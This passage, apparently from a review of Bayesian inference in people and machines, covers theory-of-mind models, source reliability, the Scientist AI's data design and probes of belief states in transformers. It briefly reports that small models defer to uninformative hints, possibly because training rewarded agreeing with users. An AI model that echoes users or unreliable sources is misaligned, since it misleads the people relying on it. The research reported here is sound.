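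The model's scores had a correlation of 0.76 with people's ratings. The researchers set the probability thresholds to fit those ratings, but even the least favourable thresholds they tried gave 0.71. Removing parts of the model lowered the correlation much more. It fell to 0.10 in a version where the character already knew what was in every box. In a version where the character moved closer to the gem without planning to fetch keys first, it fell to 0.40, and to 0.07 for sentences about the character's initial beliefs. The best result from a general-purpose language model was 0.52, from GPT-4o, which had also seen people's ratings of other sentences about the same scene. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its result is weak evidence about current models.

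People don't mention every belief they could infer. If Sally empties her fruit basket while looking for her keys, an onlooker is more likely to say that she thinks the keys are in the basket than that she thinks she owns a basket. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, asked 41 people to rank three statements about a character's beliefs in each of 18 scenarios, putting first the description they would most naturally give.

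The researchers compared people's rankings with three qualities of a statement. Accuracy was the probability that the statement was true, and informativity was how much it would tell a listener who could see the scene. Causal relevance depended on whether the character would have acted differently without the belief, whether the belief would have been enough to produce the action, and how expected the belief was. Causal relevance correlated with the rankings at 0.81, accuracy at 0.36, and informativity at 0.43.

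Accuracy was at a disadvantage because the researchers had deliberately chosen statements that were all plausible. Accuracy and informativity together reached 0.68, and their combined rankings were often close to those based on causal relevance. Still, when people describe what others think, they evidently select beliefs and favor those that explain something. A learner that treated these descriptions as complete would be mistaken.

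### Language models as a source of hypotheses

In all these experiments, researchers decided in advance which beliefs and wants were possible. Several recent systems use a language model to propose them instead. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) use a language model to generate hypotheses and estimate how probable the observed actions are under each, then compute the posterior with Bayes' rule. On a task based on earlier inverse-planning experiments, this combination came close to the optimal answers. It also did better than language models alone, even when it used a small model that usually does badly on such tasks.

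Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoToM*, automate the choice of variables too. Given a story and a question, their program proposes a set of hidden variables, such as a goal and a belief. A language model suggests a few values for each and estimates the probabilities that link them. If the answer is still uncertain, the program tries adding another variable or looking further back in the story. It scores each version by

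U = −H − αn

where H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of the uncertainty that remains, n is the number of hidden variables, and α is a positive weight that penalises complexity. The researchers report state-of-the-art results on several theory-of-mind benchmarks.

This score favors confident answers, which can conflict with Bayes' rule, since that favors hypotheses that predict the data. In the café example, a model with no variable for belief assumes the person knows that A is open and gives a probability of 0.9 that they prefer B. Adding the belief variable lowers that to 0.78. The smaller model scores higher because it is simpler and more certain, although it leaves out a good explanation, that the person didn't know A was open. If the program started without the belief variable, this score would not lead it to add one.

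A language model can also replace the planner. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) describes a robot that builds a structure with a person whose target it can't see. For each possible target, a language model predicts what the person would do, then compares the predictions with what the person has done, so the robot doesn't have to calculate an optimal plan for every target. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) also takes the probabilities of actions from a language model, but in practice selects the best hypothesis instead of averaging over all hypotheses.

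The posterior is then only as accurate as the language model's estimates. If the model estimated a 0.3 chance instead of 0.1 that someone who prefers A and thinks it is open would choose B, the observer's probability that the passer-by prefers B would be 0.68 instead of 0.78. The program must also keep track of who has seen what. An observer may know that café A is open, but that fact should affect the beliefs attributed to the passer-by only if the passer-by could have noticed it. *Who Knows What* (2026) argues that existing systems seldom make this restriction explicit, and stores each agent's perspective separately to enforce it. Much of this work has yet to reach everyday settings, and *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) notes that attempts to use theory of mind in collaboration between language models remain confined to games and synthetic settings.

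### What inverse planning leaves out

If the passer-by went to B to meet a friend, no row of the café table is correct. The observer will still divide all the probability among the four rows, with most of it going to a preference for B. A language model may suggest meeting a friend as an explanation when a researcher did not, but it can also omit possible explanations.

Longer lists take more computing. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allowed the probabilities in a belief to vary only in steps of one third. That gives 220 beliefs for ten possible arrangements of keys, and 171,700 for a hundred. Their scenarios involved between 120 and 5,940 combinations of goals, beliefs and arrangements, and the largest took about 20 seconds of computing for each action observed. For every combination, the program must also work out what the character would do. Because exact planning under uncertainty is intractable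 in general, it saves time by finding the shortest route in each possible arrangement and averaging the lengths.

The amount of computation grows again when the agent is thinking about other agents. To predict someone who is trying to guess a friend's plans, the observer has to solve the friend's planning problem as part of solving the first person's. If each person could be in any of 120 mental states, the observer has to consider 14,400 pairs, and a third person brings the total to more than 1.7 million combinations. Baker and colleagues modelled an observer watching someone who wasn't thinking about anyone else. They leave open whether the approach can handle a thought such as Harold's opinion of how beautiful Julie wants him to think she is.

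Softmax allows for mistakes but treats them as random and independent, and many human errors are neither. Suppose the passer-by prefers A, knows it is open, and walks to B every day out of habit. Each walk multiplies the odds in favour of a preference for B by nine. After five days the odds are 59,049 times higher, and the observer is almost certain, wrongly, that the passer-by prefers B. Lowering β would slow this down, but it would also weaken every correct inference. The best value of β also varies. For the model that matched people best in each of the three maze experiments, it was 2, 0.5 and 5 respectively.

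The model failed in a related way in the study of which beliefs people mention. In one scenario, the character walked to a distant box although a nearer one might also have held the key. Participants were willing to say that the character thought the key was in one of the two boxes. The model ranked that statement low because a rational player with that belief would have checked the nearer box first. Ying and colleagues suggest using a planner with limited rationality, which can choose a poor intermediate step.

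Baker and colleagues point out that people may make the same mistake as the model. Walking to food is an old and familiar problem, and people may well be good at it. In other settings they may expect one another to be more rational than they are, which could be why demonstrations of irrational choice are so surprising. A model that reproduces human judgements perfectly would then share that error, but a learner scored on predicting what people actually do would lose bits each time it made the error.

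## How a Bayesian learner explains what people say

Saying something is an action, so a learner can explain it the same way it explains a walk to a café. What people say depends on the facts, what they believe, what they want and whom they are talking to. If a passer-by tells a friend that café A is closed, it may well be closed. But the passer-by may have misread the sign, or may want company on the way to café B. A learner has to divide its probability among explanations like these, and the same calculation gives the probability that café A is closed.

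### What a speaker chooses to say

In 2012 the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced the rational speech act model, in which a listener interprets words by asking why the speaker chose them over the alternatives. The model starts with an imaginary literal listener, L₀, who only rules out whatever the words contradict. The speaker, S, chooses words that would lead this literal listener to the truth. The actual listener, L, then applies Bayes' rule to the speaker's choice:

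L₀(w | u) ∝ ⟦u⟧(w) P(w)

S(u | w) ∝ exp(α [log L₀(w | u) − C(u)])

L(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) P(w)

Here w is a state of the world and u is an utterance. The term ⟦u⟧(w) is 1 if u is literally true in w and 0 otherwise, and C(u) is the effort of saying u. The middle line is the softmax rule again, with α in place of β and informativeness as the speaker's goal.

Suppose a teacher who could say "all" or "some" says that some of the students passed a test. The listener initially thinks it equally likely that all of them passed and that only some did. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener still gives each a probability of one half, whereas "all" would have made that listener certain that all passed. If α is 1 and both words take equal effort, a teacher whose students all passed says "some" with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 1), or one third. If only some passed, the teacher always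 says "some", because "all" would be false. The listener therefore gives a probability of 0.75 to only some having passed, or about 0.94 if α is 4. The inference is weaker if the teacher has marked only half the papers, because that teacher couldn't have said "all" even if it were true.

What people leave out has causes too. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) cites a finding that language models lean toward describing bananas as green. This is probably because few writers mention that a banana is yellow. Wagner and Abend argue that next-word probabilities match how often things happen only if people report events faithfully and without selection. They recommend asking the model to state a probability in its answer instead. A learner with a model of the speaker could also correct for the selection, since it would expect people not to mention a yellow banana's colour.

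### Learning from advice

Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, built a program that combines a speaker model with direct experience. The program plays simple video games whose rules it has to discover, and updates its beliefs by

P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

T is a theory of the game's rules, written as a short program, E is what has happened in play so far, and L is a message of advice from an earlier player. To estimate P(L | T), the researchers give a language model a description of T and calculate the probability it assigns to that exact message. "Avoid yellow at all cost!" is more probable from a player who thinks yellow objects kill than from one who doesn't. Only the differences between theories affect the posterior, so the language model doesn't have to imitate people precisely.

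The researchers compared the program with 120 people on ten games. Advice from earlier human players cut the median number of attempts needed from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the program. In four of the games, players warned about a danger died 37 to 67 per cent less often. A language model that played the games itself didn't learn significantly better with advice.

About 11 per cent of the human messages contained errors. In one game, a message wrongly warned that green blocks were dangerous. The person and the program that received it never touched green blocks in the first three rounds, while other players touched them about five times on average. The program could not account for a mistaken adviser, because it defines P(L | T) as the probability that someone who believes T would send the message. When it evaluates the true theory, it therefore assumes that the adviser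 believes that theory too. Colas and colleagues leave judging the reliability of advice to future work.

### Ten witnesses and ten copies

To allow for mistakes and lies, a learner needs more latent variables. Let x be whether a claim is true, b whether the source believes it, r how reliably the source forms beliefs, and m the source's motive for speaking. The probability that the source makes the assertion u is then

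P(u | x) = Σ P(u | b, m) P(b | x, r) P(r) P(m)

where the sum runs over every combination of b, r and m.

Suppose a claim has a prior of 0.01 and its source forms the right belief seven times in eight. The source always asserts the claim if it believes it. If it doesn't, one time in five it has a motive to assert the claim anyway, and does. The source therefore asserts a true claim with probability 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.2 = 0.9, and a false one with probability 0.125 + 0.875 × 0.2 = 0.3.

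One assertion triples the odds, from 1 to 99 to 3 to 99, so the claim's probability rises to about 3 per cent. Ten independent sources multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049, to about 600 to 1 in favour. But if nine of the ten copied the first, those nine add no evidence, and the probability stays at about 3 per cent.

Usually the learner doesn't know whether the sources copied. Suppose it starts with a 0.1 probability that they all repeat a single original and a 0.9 probability that they are independent. The table gives the probability that the claim is true when every source asserts it.

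| Sources | Certainly independent | One in ten chance of copying | Certainly copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 71% | 16% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 12% | 2.9% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 3.1% | 2.9% |

In the middle column, more agreement eventually makes the claim less credible. Fifty independent sources that each assert a true claim nine times in ten would all agree only about once in 200 cases, whereas sources that copy always agree. After ten assertions, the probability that the sources copied has risen from 0.1 to 0.91, so the learner has found out more about the sources than about the claim.

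Learning the source's motive also changes the calculation. If the learner discovers that someone paid the source to make the claim regardless of what it believed, the assertion is equally probable whether or not the claim is true, and the claim's probability returns to 1 per cent. If the source would make the claim only if it believed it, as with an embarrassing admission, one assertion multiplies the odds by 0.875/0.125, or seven.

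The learner can estimate reliability from claims it can check. Suppose every level of reliability was equally probable at first. A source that got 18 of 20 yes-or-no questions right then has an estimated 19/22 chance, about 0.86, of getting the next one right. For a source that got 10 of 20 right, the estimate is 0.5, so its answer to another such question carries no information.

### Recording who said what

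The Scientist AI's training data record most text as communication acts, which state that someone said something. For example, it can be true that Yoshua said "Hello!", even though "Hello!" itself is neither true nor false. Bengio and colleagues call the conversion into this format contextualisation. The data mark a statement as a factual observation only if it reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven result. Everything else, including the theories in scientific papers, becomes a communication act labelled with its source, venue and date.

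The design also requires the learner to consider whether each claim is true. A network called the Explainer proposes hidden statements that might account for an observation, and the Predictor assigns them probabilities. When the observation is that someone asserted x, the Explainer must include x itself among the hidden statements, and it can add other causes, such as the speaker's psychology or culture. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio says that including x forces the network to assign the claim a probability, but not to accept it as true.

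This requirement trains the network to assign probabilities to facts, even on topics where the data contain only what people have said. Users can then ask about the world in the same factual form, and should get the learner's own estimate instead of a prediction of what someone would say. LawZero's safety case for the Scientist AI builds on this data format.

Bengio and colleagues set out what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Mislabelling a measurement as a communication act only makes the learner too cautious about it. Mislabelling a false claim as a factual observation is worse, because the learner then takes the claim as given and no amount of contrary testimony can correct it. They accept that rare errors will occur, and propose treating records as communication acts by default, checking for suspicious records and leaving room for extra uncertainty.

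### Claims whose truth explains little

The truth of a claim is one possible explanation for why people make it, but not necessarily the best one. Propaganda, myths and shared errors are a useful test of the assumption that hidden facts will be central to the best hypotheses, because people repeat such claims widely for reasons other than their truth.

Suppose ten newspapers announce a record harvest on the same morning, in identical wording, and none mentions the empty shops. A government order would predict the timing, the wording and the silence, none of which a record harvest would predict. If neighbouring villages tell similar stories about a god who makes thunder with a hammer, the history of retelling, rather than the god's existence, predicts which version each village tells. Many people believe that astronauts can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon with the naked eye. A learner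 can predict who will repeat this from how the belief spread through books and conversation, but not from what is visible from the Moon.

Facts still explain what people say in all these cases, but they are facts about an order, a tradition and a chain of copying. The assumption allows for this, since Bengio and colleagues count everything except communication acts as factual, including people's mental states. The claim that people usually say things because they are true is stronger, and whether it holds depends on the subject. In the worked example, after one assertion there is a 57 per cent chance that the claim is false and the source doesn't believe it, a 40 per cent chance of an honest mistake, and a 3 per cent chance that the claim is true. If the prior had been 0.5, as it might be for a shop's opening hours, the claim would have a 75 per cent chance of being true.

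In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that an ordinary language model trained on it would start to repeat it, while a learner with contextualised data would only learn more about the people who write such things. The data format alone can't guarantee this. If the learner treated the posts as independent and each one tripled the odds of a flat Earth, nineteen posts would overcome a prior of one in a billion. The learner also needs hypotheses about copying and shared motives, with high enough priors to compete. Verified measurements of the Earth help too, because the flat-Earth hypothesis would have to explain both the measurements and the posts.

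A different objection is that contextualisation might take a side in the philosophical dispute over whether moral claims such as "torture is wrong" can be true or false. Bengio and colleagues reply that it records only that a certain person said the sentence, and everyone agrees that such a record is either true or false. They don't promise that the system will find the moral truth, and they limit their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value. This settles how to store a moral claim, but not what a probability for the claim itself would mean.

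In history or psychology, nearly all the data may be testimony. Bengio and colleagues reply that the compulsory truth variables still provide training there, that measurements and proofs in other fields show the network what distinguishes a factual statement, and that the structure of language should help it apply this distinction to testimony-heavy fields. But testimony alone can leave the labels ambiguous. If a learner swapped "true" and "false" for every claim in a field, changed the priors to match and assumed that sources tend to assert falsehoods, it would predict the same testimony equally well. Only its original priors, or a connection to something verified, would count against the swap.

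Bengio and colleagues expect such connections to be plentiful, because the words that name a hidden fact also occur in paraphrases, contradictions and measurements. After the 2025 talk, Bengio was asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He named the risk that a latent variable's meaning would drift away from its wording, and could not completely rule it out. The 2026 paper suggests asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something people say, and checking whether the answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. So far its authors have argued for these premises but have not measured whether they hold.

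### Whether trained models weigh their sources

Existing language models train on text without these labels, but learning which sources to trust should still help them predict it. Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* by training a language model on questions about famous people, with their names replaced by random aliases. Other training texts defined the aliases, for example by stating that xyz was Cleopatra. Each definition carried one of two random tags. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the answers in the data, and those with the unreliable tag never did.

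The researchers then trained the model on new definitions without any questions. Afterwards, its answers reflected the definitions with the reliable tag more than those with the unreliable tag, although nothing in the second stage of training rewarded the difference. The researchers used only toy data, and the effect was small but statistically significant. It was stronger in larger models. On one test, definitions with a tag new to the model influenced its answers even more than those with the reliable tag, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

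The researchers could not recover the tag from the model's internal activity while it was answering, so it probably wasn't looking up the source then. The model seems to have absorbed more from definitions with the reliable tag as it read them. A model that absorbs a claim and loses track of its source can't reverse its conclusions if it later finds out that the source was a fraud, as a Bayesian learner that kept the source on record could.

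A model has to recognise real sources from their writing, because they don't carry tags. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suggest that models group writers into truthful and untruthful personas, using features such as formality and agreement with known facts. They trained a model called Alpaca to give true answers to questions that invite popular misconceptions. People then judged 58 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions truthful, up from 32 per cent before the training. Training on ordinary trivia produced no such gain. On another set of misconceptions, however, the share of truthful answers rose only from 54 to 59 per cent, within the margin of error.

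Joshi and colleagues also trained small networks on arithmetic from invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and each agent tended to use one or the other. When some agents in the training data were truthful about every operator, the network predicted that a new truthful agent would also be truthful about an operator it had not yet seen that agent use. When the training agents were truthful about different operators, the network no longer generalized this way. It predicted false answers even from the most truthful new agents, because the most similar agent in the training data had used the false meaning. A learner can use an agent's reliability on one topic to predict its reliability on another only if honesty or competence on those topics goes together in the learner's data. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the feature truthful agents share might be superficial,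 such as a formal style, which a liar could copy.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, by Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), describes a related pressure. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a network that can tell them from false ones will predict the rest of the text better. Their one-layer network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false.

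Models can still misjudge a source that the prompt describes to them. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, gave small language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a certain answer was right. On a question with four options, a hint from a source that is right with probability r, and otherwise picks a wrong answer at random, should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by

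3r / (1 − r)

At r = 0.9 this is 27. At r = 0.25, which is pure guessing, it is 1, so the hint should have no effect. Below 0.25, the hint should count against the answer.

On average, a hint changed the log-odds of an answer by about the same amount whatever probability the model had given that answer beforehand, as Bayes' rule requires for evidence of a fixed strength. But the models misjudged how strong the hints were as evidence. The professor's hints had the most influence, but the friend's had almost the same effect as the dog's. Models from the Qwen and Gemma families moved toward the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was right 25 per cent of the time, or never. They did move away from an answer when the hint said it was wrong.

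Learning to predict text may not cause this. In a synthetic experiment, Guo and colleagues rewarded a small network equally for following an informative source and an uninformative one, and it learned to follow both. Training that rewards a language model for agreeing with users could have a similar effect. The models they tested have only two or three billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the best current systems.

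Larger models have made similar mistakes. *The SMeL Test* (2025) asked models to summarise material from a reliable and an unreliable source, and told them to ignore the unreliable one. None excluded it entirely. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was unknown, the unknown source influenced 43 per cent of the summaries by Llama 3.3 70B and 24 per cent of those by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on meaningless but profound-sounding New Age statements. People rate these statements as more credible when they come from a scientist than from a spiritual leader, by 0.64 points on a seven-point scale. The models favored the spiritual leader in ten of twelve comparisons and showed no clear preference in the other two. Their responses may reflect how typical a statement is of a speaker rather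 than how credible the speaker makes it. If spiritual leaders say such things whether or not they are true, a Bayesian learner should treat the assertion as weaker evidence of its truth.

The models did better when Guan gave them a track record. In an invented village, one forecaster had predicted the river level correctly in 18 of 20 weeks and another in 10 of 20. Support from the better forecaster raised the models' confidence in a new river forecast by 15.5 to 41.1 percentage points more than support from the other did. A Bayesian starting at even odds and using the earlier accuracy estimates of 0.86 and 0.5 would show a difference of about 36 points.

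Guan then had the forecasters explain local events, such as a fever that returned each summer. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster extra credit for natural explanations, such as nearby goat pens, but almost no extra credit for spiritual ones, such as spirits in a burial ground. Low priors account for part of this, because evidence that triples the odds raises a probability of 50 per cent to 75, but one of 2 per cent only to about 6. When Guan asked the models to answer as villagers in a world where spirits exist, the spiritual explanations started higher, but the gap remained in four of the five. The models also trusted the forecaster's natural explanations less if the forecaster attributed the accurate predictions to a river spirit. Guan never reveals what caused the events, so we can't tell from this test whether the models were right to limit their trust. A Bayesian learner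 would limit it too if, in its data, people who are good at forecasting rivers know no more than anyone else about spirits.

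## What networks trained to predict learn about hidden causes

A neural network trained only to predict the next item in a sequence receives neither the sequence's hidden causes nor a list of hypotheses about them. To test whether it infers hidden causes anyway, researchers generate sequences from a process they control, calculate what an ideal Bayesian would believe after each item, and look for a representation of that belief inside the trained network.

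### Why good prediction depends on the belief state

Suppose an observer checks a tenant's lamp once an hour but can't see whether the tenant is home. The lamp is on with probability 0.8 if the tenant is home and 0.2 if not. After each check, there is a 0.1 chance that the tenant leaves or comes back. This is a hidden Markov model, in which hidden states change at random and each state gives every observation a fixed probability. The observer's belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the observations so far.

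Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, write the update as

η′ = η Tₓ / (η Tₓ 1)

Here η lists the probabilities of the hidden states before observation x, and η′ lists them afterwards. The table Tₓ gives, for each pair of states, the probability of producing x in the first and then moving to the second. Multiplying η Tₓ by 1, a column of ones, adds up its entries, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to one. If the observer starts at even odds and sees the lamp on, the "home" entry of η Tₓ is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.37, and the "away" entry is 0.13. Dividing 0.37 by their total gives a 0.74 chance that the tenant will be home at the next check.

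After three checks with the lamp on, the probability that the tenant is home is 0.86, and the best forecast that the lamp will be on next time is 0.72. If the lamp was off twice and then on, the probability is 0.45 and the forecast is 0.47. Both histories end with the lamp on, so a predictor that kept only the last observation would give them the same forecast. The best forecast is always 0.2 + 0.6b, where b is the probability that the tenant is home, so the observer can keep b and discard the rest of the history.

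Some belief states give the same forecast for the next observation but different forecasts for later ones. Shai and colleagues describe a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random digit. Whether an observer has seen 01 or 10, the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the digit after that is certain to be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that treated the two histories as the same because their next forecasts agreed would go wrong one step later.

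A recurrent network passes a fixed-size summary from one step to the next, so it must keep the belief state's information in that summary to predict perfectly. Transformers can look back at every earlier token. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that accurate next-token prediction therefore doesn't force a transformer to compress the past into a belief state. Whether it does so has to be tested by experiment.

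### Belief states inside trained networks

Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences in a three-letter alphabet, generated by a process called Mess3 that has three hidden states. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. The beliefs that an ideal observer can reach in Mess3 form a fractal in this triangle. They recorded the network's activations, the 64 numbers it computes at each position. They then fitted a linear regression, called a probe, to estimate the ideal observer's belief from the activations. The probe's estimates reproduced the fractal.

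The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted the probe to 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs so that they no longer matched their sequences, the probe placed all the points near the centre of the triangle.

In a second process, two random bits are followed by a third that depends on whether they differ. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next bit. Distances between the network's representations closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between next-bit forecasts (R² = 0.31). The network had kept information that is useful only for predicting later bits. The probe could recover the whole belief state only from all the layers together.

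An exact Bayesian update needs the previous belief, so it must go through the sequence in order, whereas a transformer processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out how a one-layer transformer trained on Mess3 approximates these updates. Its attention mechanism, which gathers information from earlier positions, adds up a separate correction for each earlier letter. In one version of Mess3, the weight on a letter was multiplied by 0.55 for each further step back. The sums form a fractal that differs from the fractal of exact beliefs, and the next stage of the network transforms it into a close match.

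A network may learn about hidden states other than the ones that produced the data. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same sequences, and Shai and colleagues expect networks to learn the smallest. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, tested processes that no finite hidden Markov model can generate. A model with a single quantum bit can generate one of these processes, and the trained networks' activations matched beliefs about that bit. For another process, the activations matched beliefs about the state of a model from a hypothetical theory more general than quantum mechanics. Randomly initialised networks showed neither pattern. Training for prediction rewards only a compact summary of the past, and the trained networks had found one for each process.

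Text has many hidden causes at once. Ten independent causes with two values each have 1,024 joint states, but an observer can track them with ten probabilities. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that networks use this more compact form, with a separate set of directions in their activations for each cause.

### A planted cause, common causes and poker

Nobody knows the hidden causes of ordinary English well enough to calculate an ideal belief about them. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) therefore added a known hidden cause to the text. While the language model Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions, arranged in a ring. At each token, the active direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours, so each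 lasted about 20 tokens on average. Jerpelea then trained a student model with 110 million parameters from scratch on 400,000 of these documents.

An ideal observer who knows the ring and the teacher's word probabilities can calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions. A linear probe of the student's activations matched this posterior with an R² of 0.49. The direction the probe ranked most likely was the true one 58 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing and 76 per cent for the ideal observer. Even the ideal observer was often wrong, partly because each token provided only about 0.07 to 0.14 bits of evidence, or 1.4 to 2.9 bits over an average stay in one direction, and identifying one of eight directions takes 3 bits.

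Jerpelea also trained a control student on text in which the active direction could jump to any of the other seven. On the same test documents, the control reached an R² of 0.41 and guessed correctly 52 per cent of the time. Most of what the probe found therefore seems to be recognition of eight subtle styles from recent words. The remaining difference of 0.08 is the evidence that the first student had learned how the hidden state moves. In support of this, the two students did equally well before the first switch in each document, where knowing the ring does not help. The first student's average activations for the eight directions also fitted the true ring better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. Jerpelea did not test whether changing the activations would change the student's predictions.

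In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, Mohammadpour and Franke (2026) tested whether small transformers track evidence about a hidden cause. They trained 45 transformers, with only 4,051 parameters each, on shuffled triplets of symbols, one for a cause and two for its effects. If each effect matches its cause 80 per cent of the time, one effect gives odds of 4 to 1 on the value of the cause. Two effects that agree give odds of 16 to 1, and two that disagree leave the odds even. The symbols came in three families, with different strengths of dependence between cause and effect. In one family, the researchers never trained the networks to predict the cause when it came after both effects.

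The networks generalised to these untrained cases, although they underestimated the combined evidence when the effects agreed. One direction in the activations encoded which value the evidence favoured, and a later step scaled it up according to the number of effects seen. When the researchers pushed the activations along this direction, the forecasts for the cause and for a missing effect changed together as Bayes' rule requires. This is stronger evidence of Bayesian inference than a readout alone, though the networks were very small. It doesn't mean that the networks had learned which symbol was the cause, because the triplets could have had exactly the same frequencies if one "effect" had produced the "cause", which then produced the other effect.

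Poker is closer to predicting people. In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a model based on GPT-2 on more than two million simulated hands. A linear probe identified the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair, about 80 per cent of the time, and a small neural network probe reached 98 per cent. Estimates of a player's chance of winning, with the opponents' cards hidden, had a correlation of 0.59 with the chances found by simulation. This correlation is moderate evidence that the model represents uncertainty about the game. The hand-rank results are weaker evidence, because the ranks follow from cards written in the text and a flexible probe may do part of the calculation itself.

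### Accurate orbits without Newton's laws

In the 17th century Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict them. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also applies to other moving bodies. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained on orbits would make the same advance. The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on positions from ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.9999.

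The researchers tested what the network had learned with an inductive-bias probe, which examines how a network generalises from a few examples. They first chose a candidate world model that assigns a state to every input. For the orbits, the state consisted of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. They then made up many small datasets in which the answer depended only on the state, trained a separate copy of the network further on each, and collected each copy's answers to new inputs. If the network has learned the world model, each copy should give the same answer to inputs in the same state, and often different answers to inputs in different states. A comparison model given the true state shows what ideal generalisation would look like.

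The orbit network did poorly, often giving similar answers for solar systems in very different states and different answers for systems in similar states. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. They got a different nonsensical formula from each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. The comparison model recovered Newton's law every time.

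The researchers found the same gap in the board game Othello. The networks' top predictions were legal moves about 90 per cent of the time, but the networks did not reliably use the state of the board when learning new tasks. When the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced an incorrect board with the same legal next moves as the real one. An ideal predictor would distinguish between such boards, because they can lead to different moves later. The networks relied mostly on distinctions that affected the next move.

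*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues set up the problem. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own random starting vector, so the network began with no information about which bins were next to each other. A linear probe could recover the positions from these vectors only with an R² of 0.86, and without accurate positions a network can't work out distances or forces. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network would learn to tolerate its own errors.

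The transformers learned different things depending on how many past positions they received. When they received the last 100, linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes recovered the forces almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. The networks that received 100 positions also predicted better, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise.

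This makes the original result less surprising. For one planet and one sun, the ellipse and the planet's place on it determine the future path as fully as Newton's laws do, so training on orbit prediction alone doesn't favor learning forces. Newton's laws become more useful when a spacecraft fires its engine or a third body comes close, but the training data contained no such events. Part of the force may also have been impossible to learn, because the force on a planet is proportional to its mass, which has almost no effect on its orbit. In their reply, Liu and colleagues looked for forces only with linear probes, so it remains unclear whether their networks would use forces in a new task, which is what Vafa and colleagues tested.

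Different training can narrow the gap. Teoh and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. With ordinary training, the model's preferred next turn was always legal, but when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, the model continued them in the same way only 65 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained a model to predict its own next activations as well as the next turn. They prove that a model that did both perfectly would have activations that form a belief state. In practice, the added training raised the share of matching continuations to 71 per cent, and the share of valid routes after forced detours from 85 to 95 per cent.

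### What a probe can establish

A successful probe shows that information is available in a network's activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes as it should. Shai and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't done this. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) ran this test on the same Mess3 network, using directions in the activations found by three methods.

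| How they chose the directions | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Search for directions that control the output | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Ordinary regression, the method of the original study, read the beliefs most accurately, but changing the activations along its directions barely affected the output. Ridge regression penalises large weights. Its directions read the beliefs a little less accurately, but changing the activations along them shifted the network's predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires. The weight that a probe puts on each independent direction explains the difference:

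weight = covariance with the belief / (variance along the direction + λ/n)

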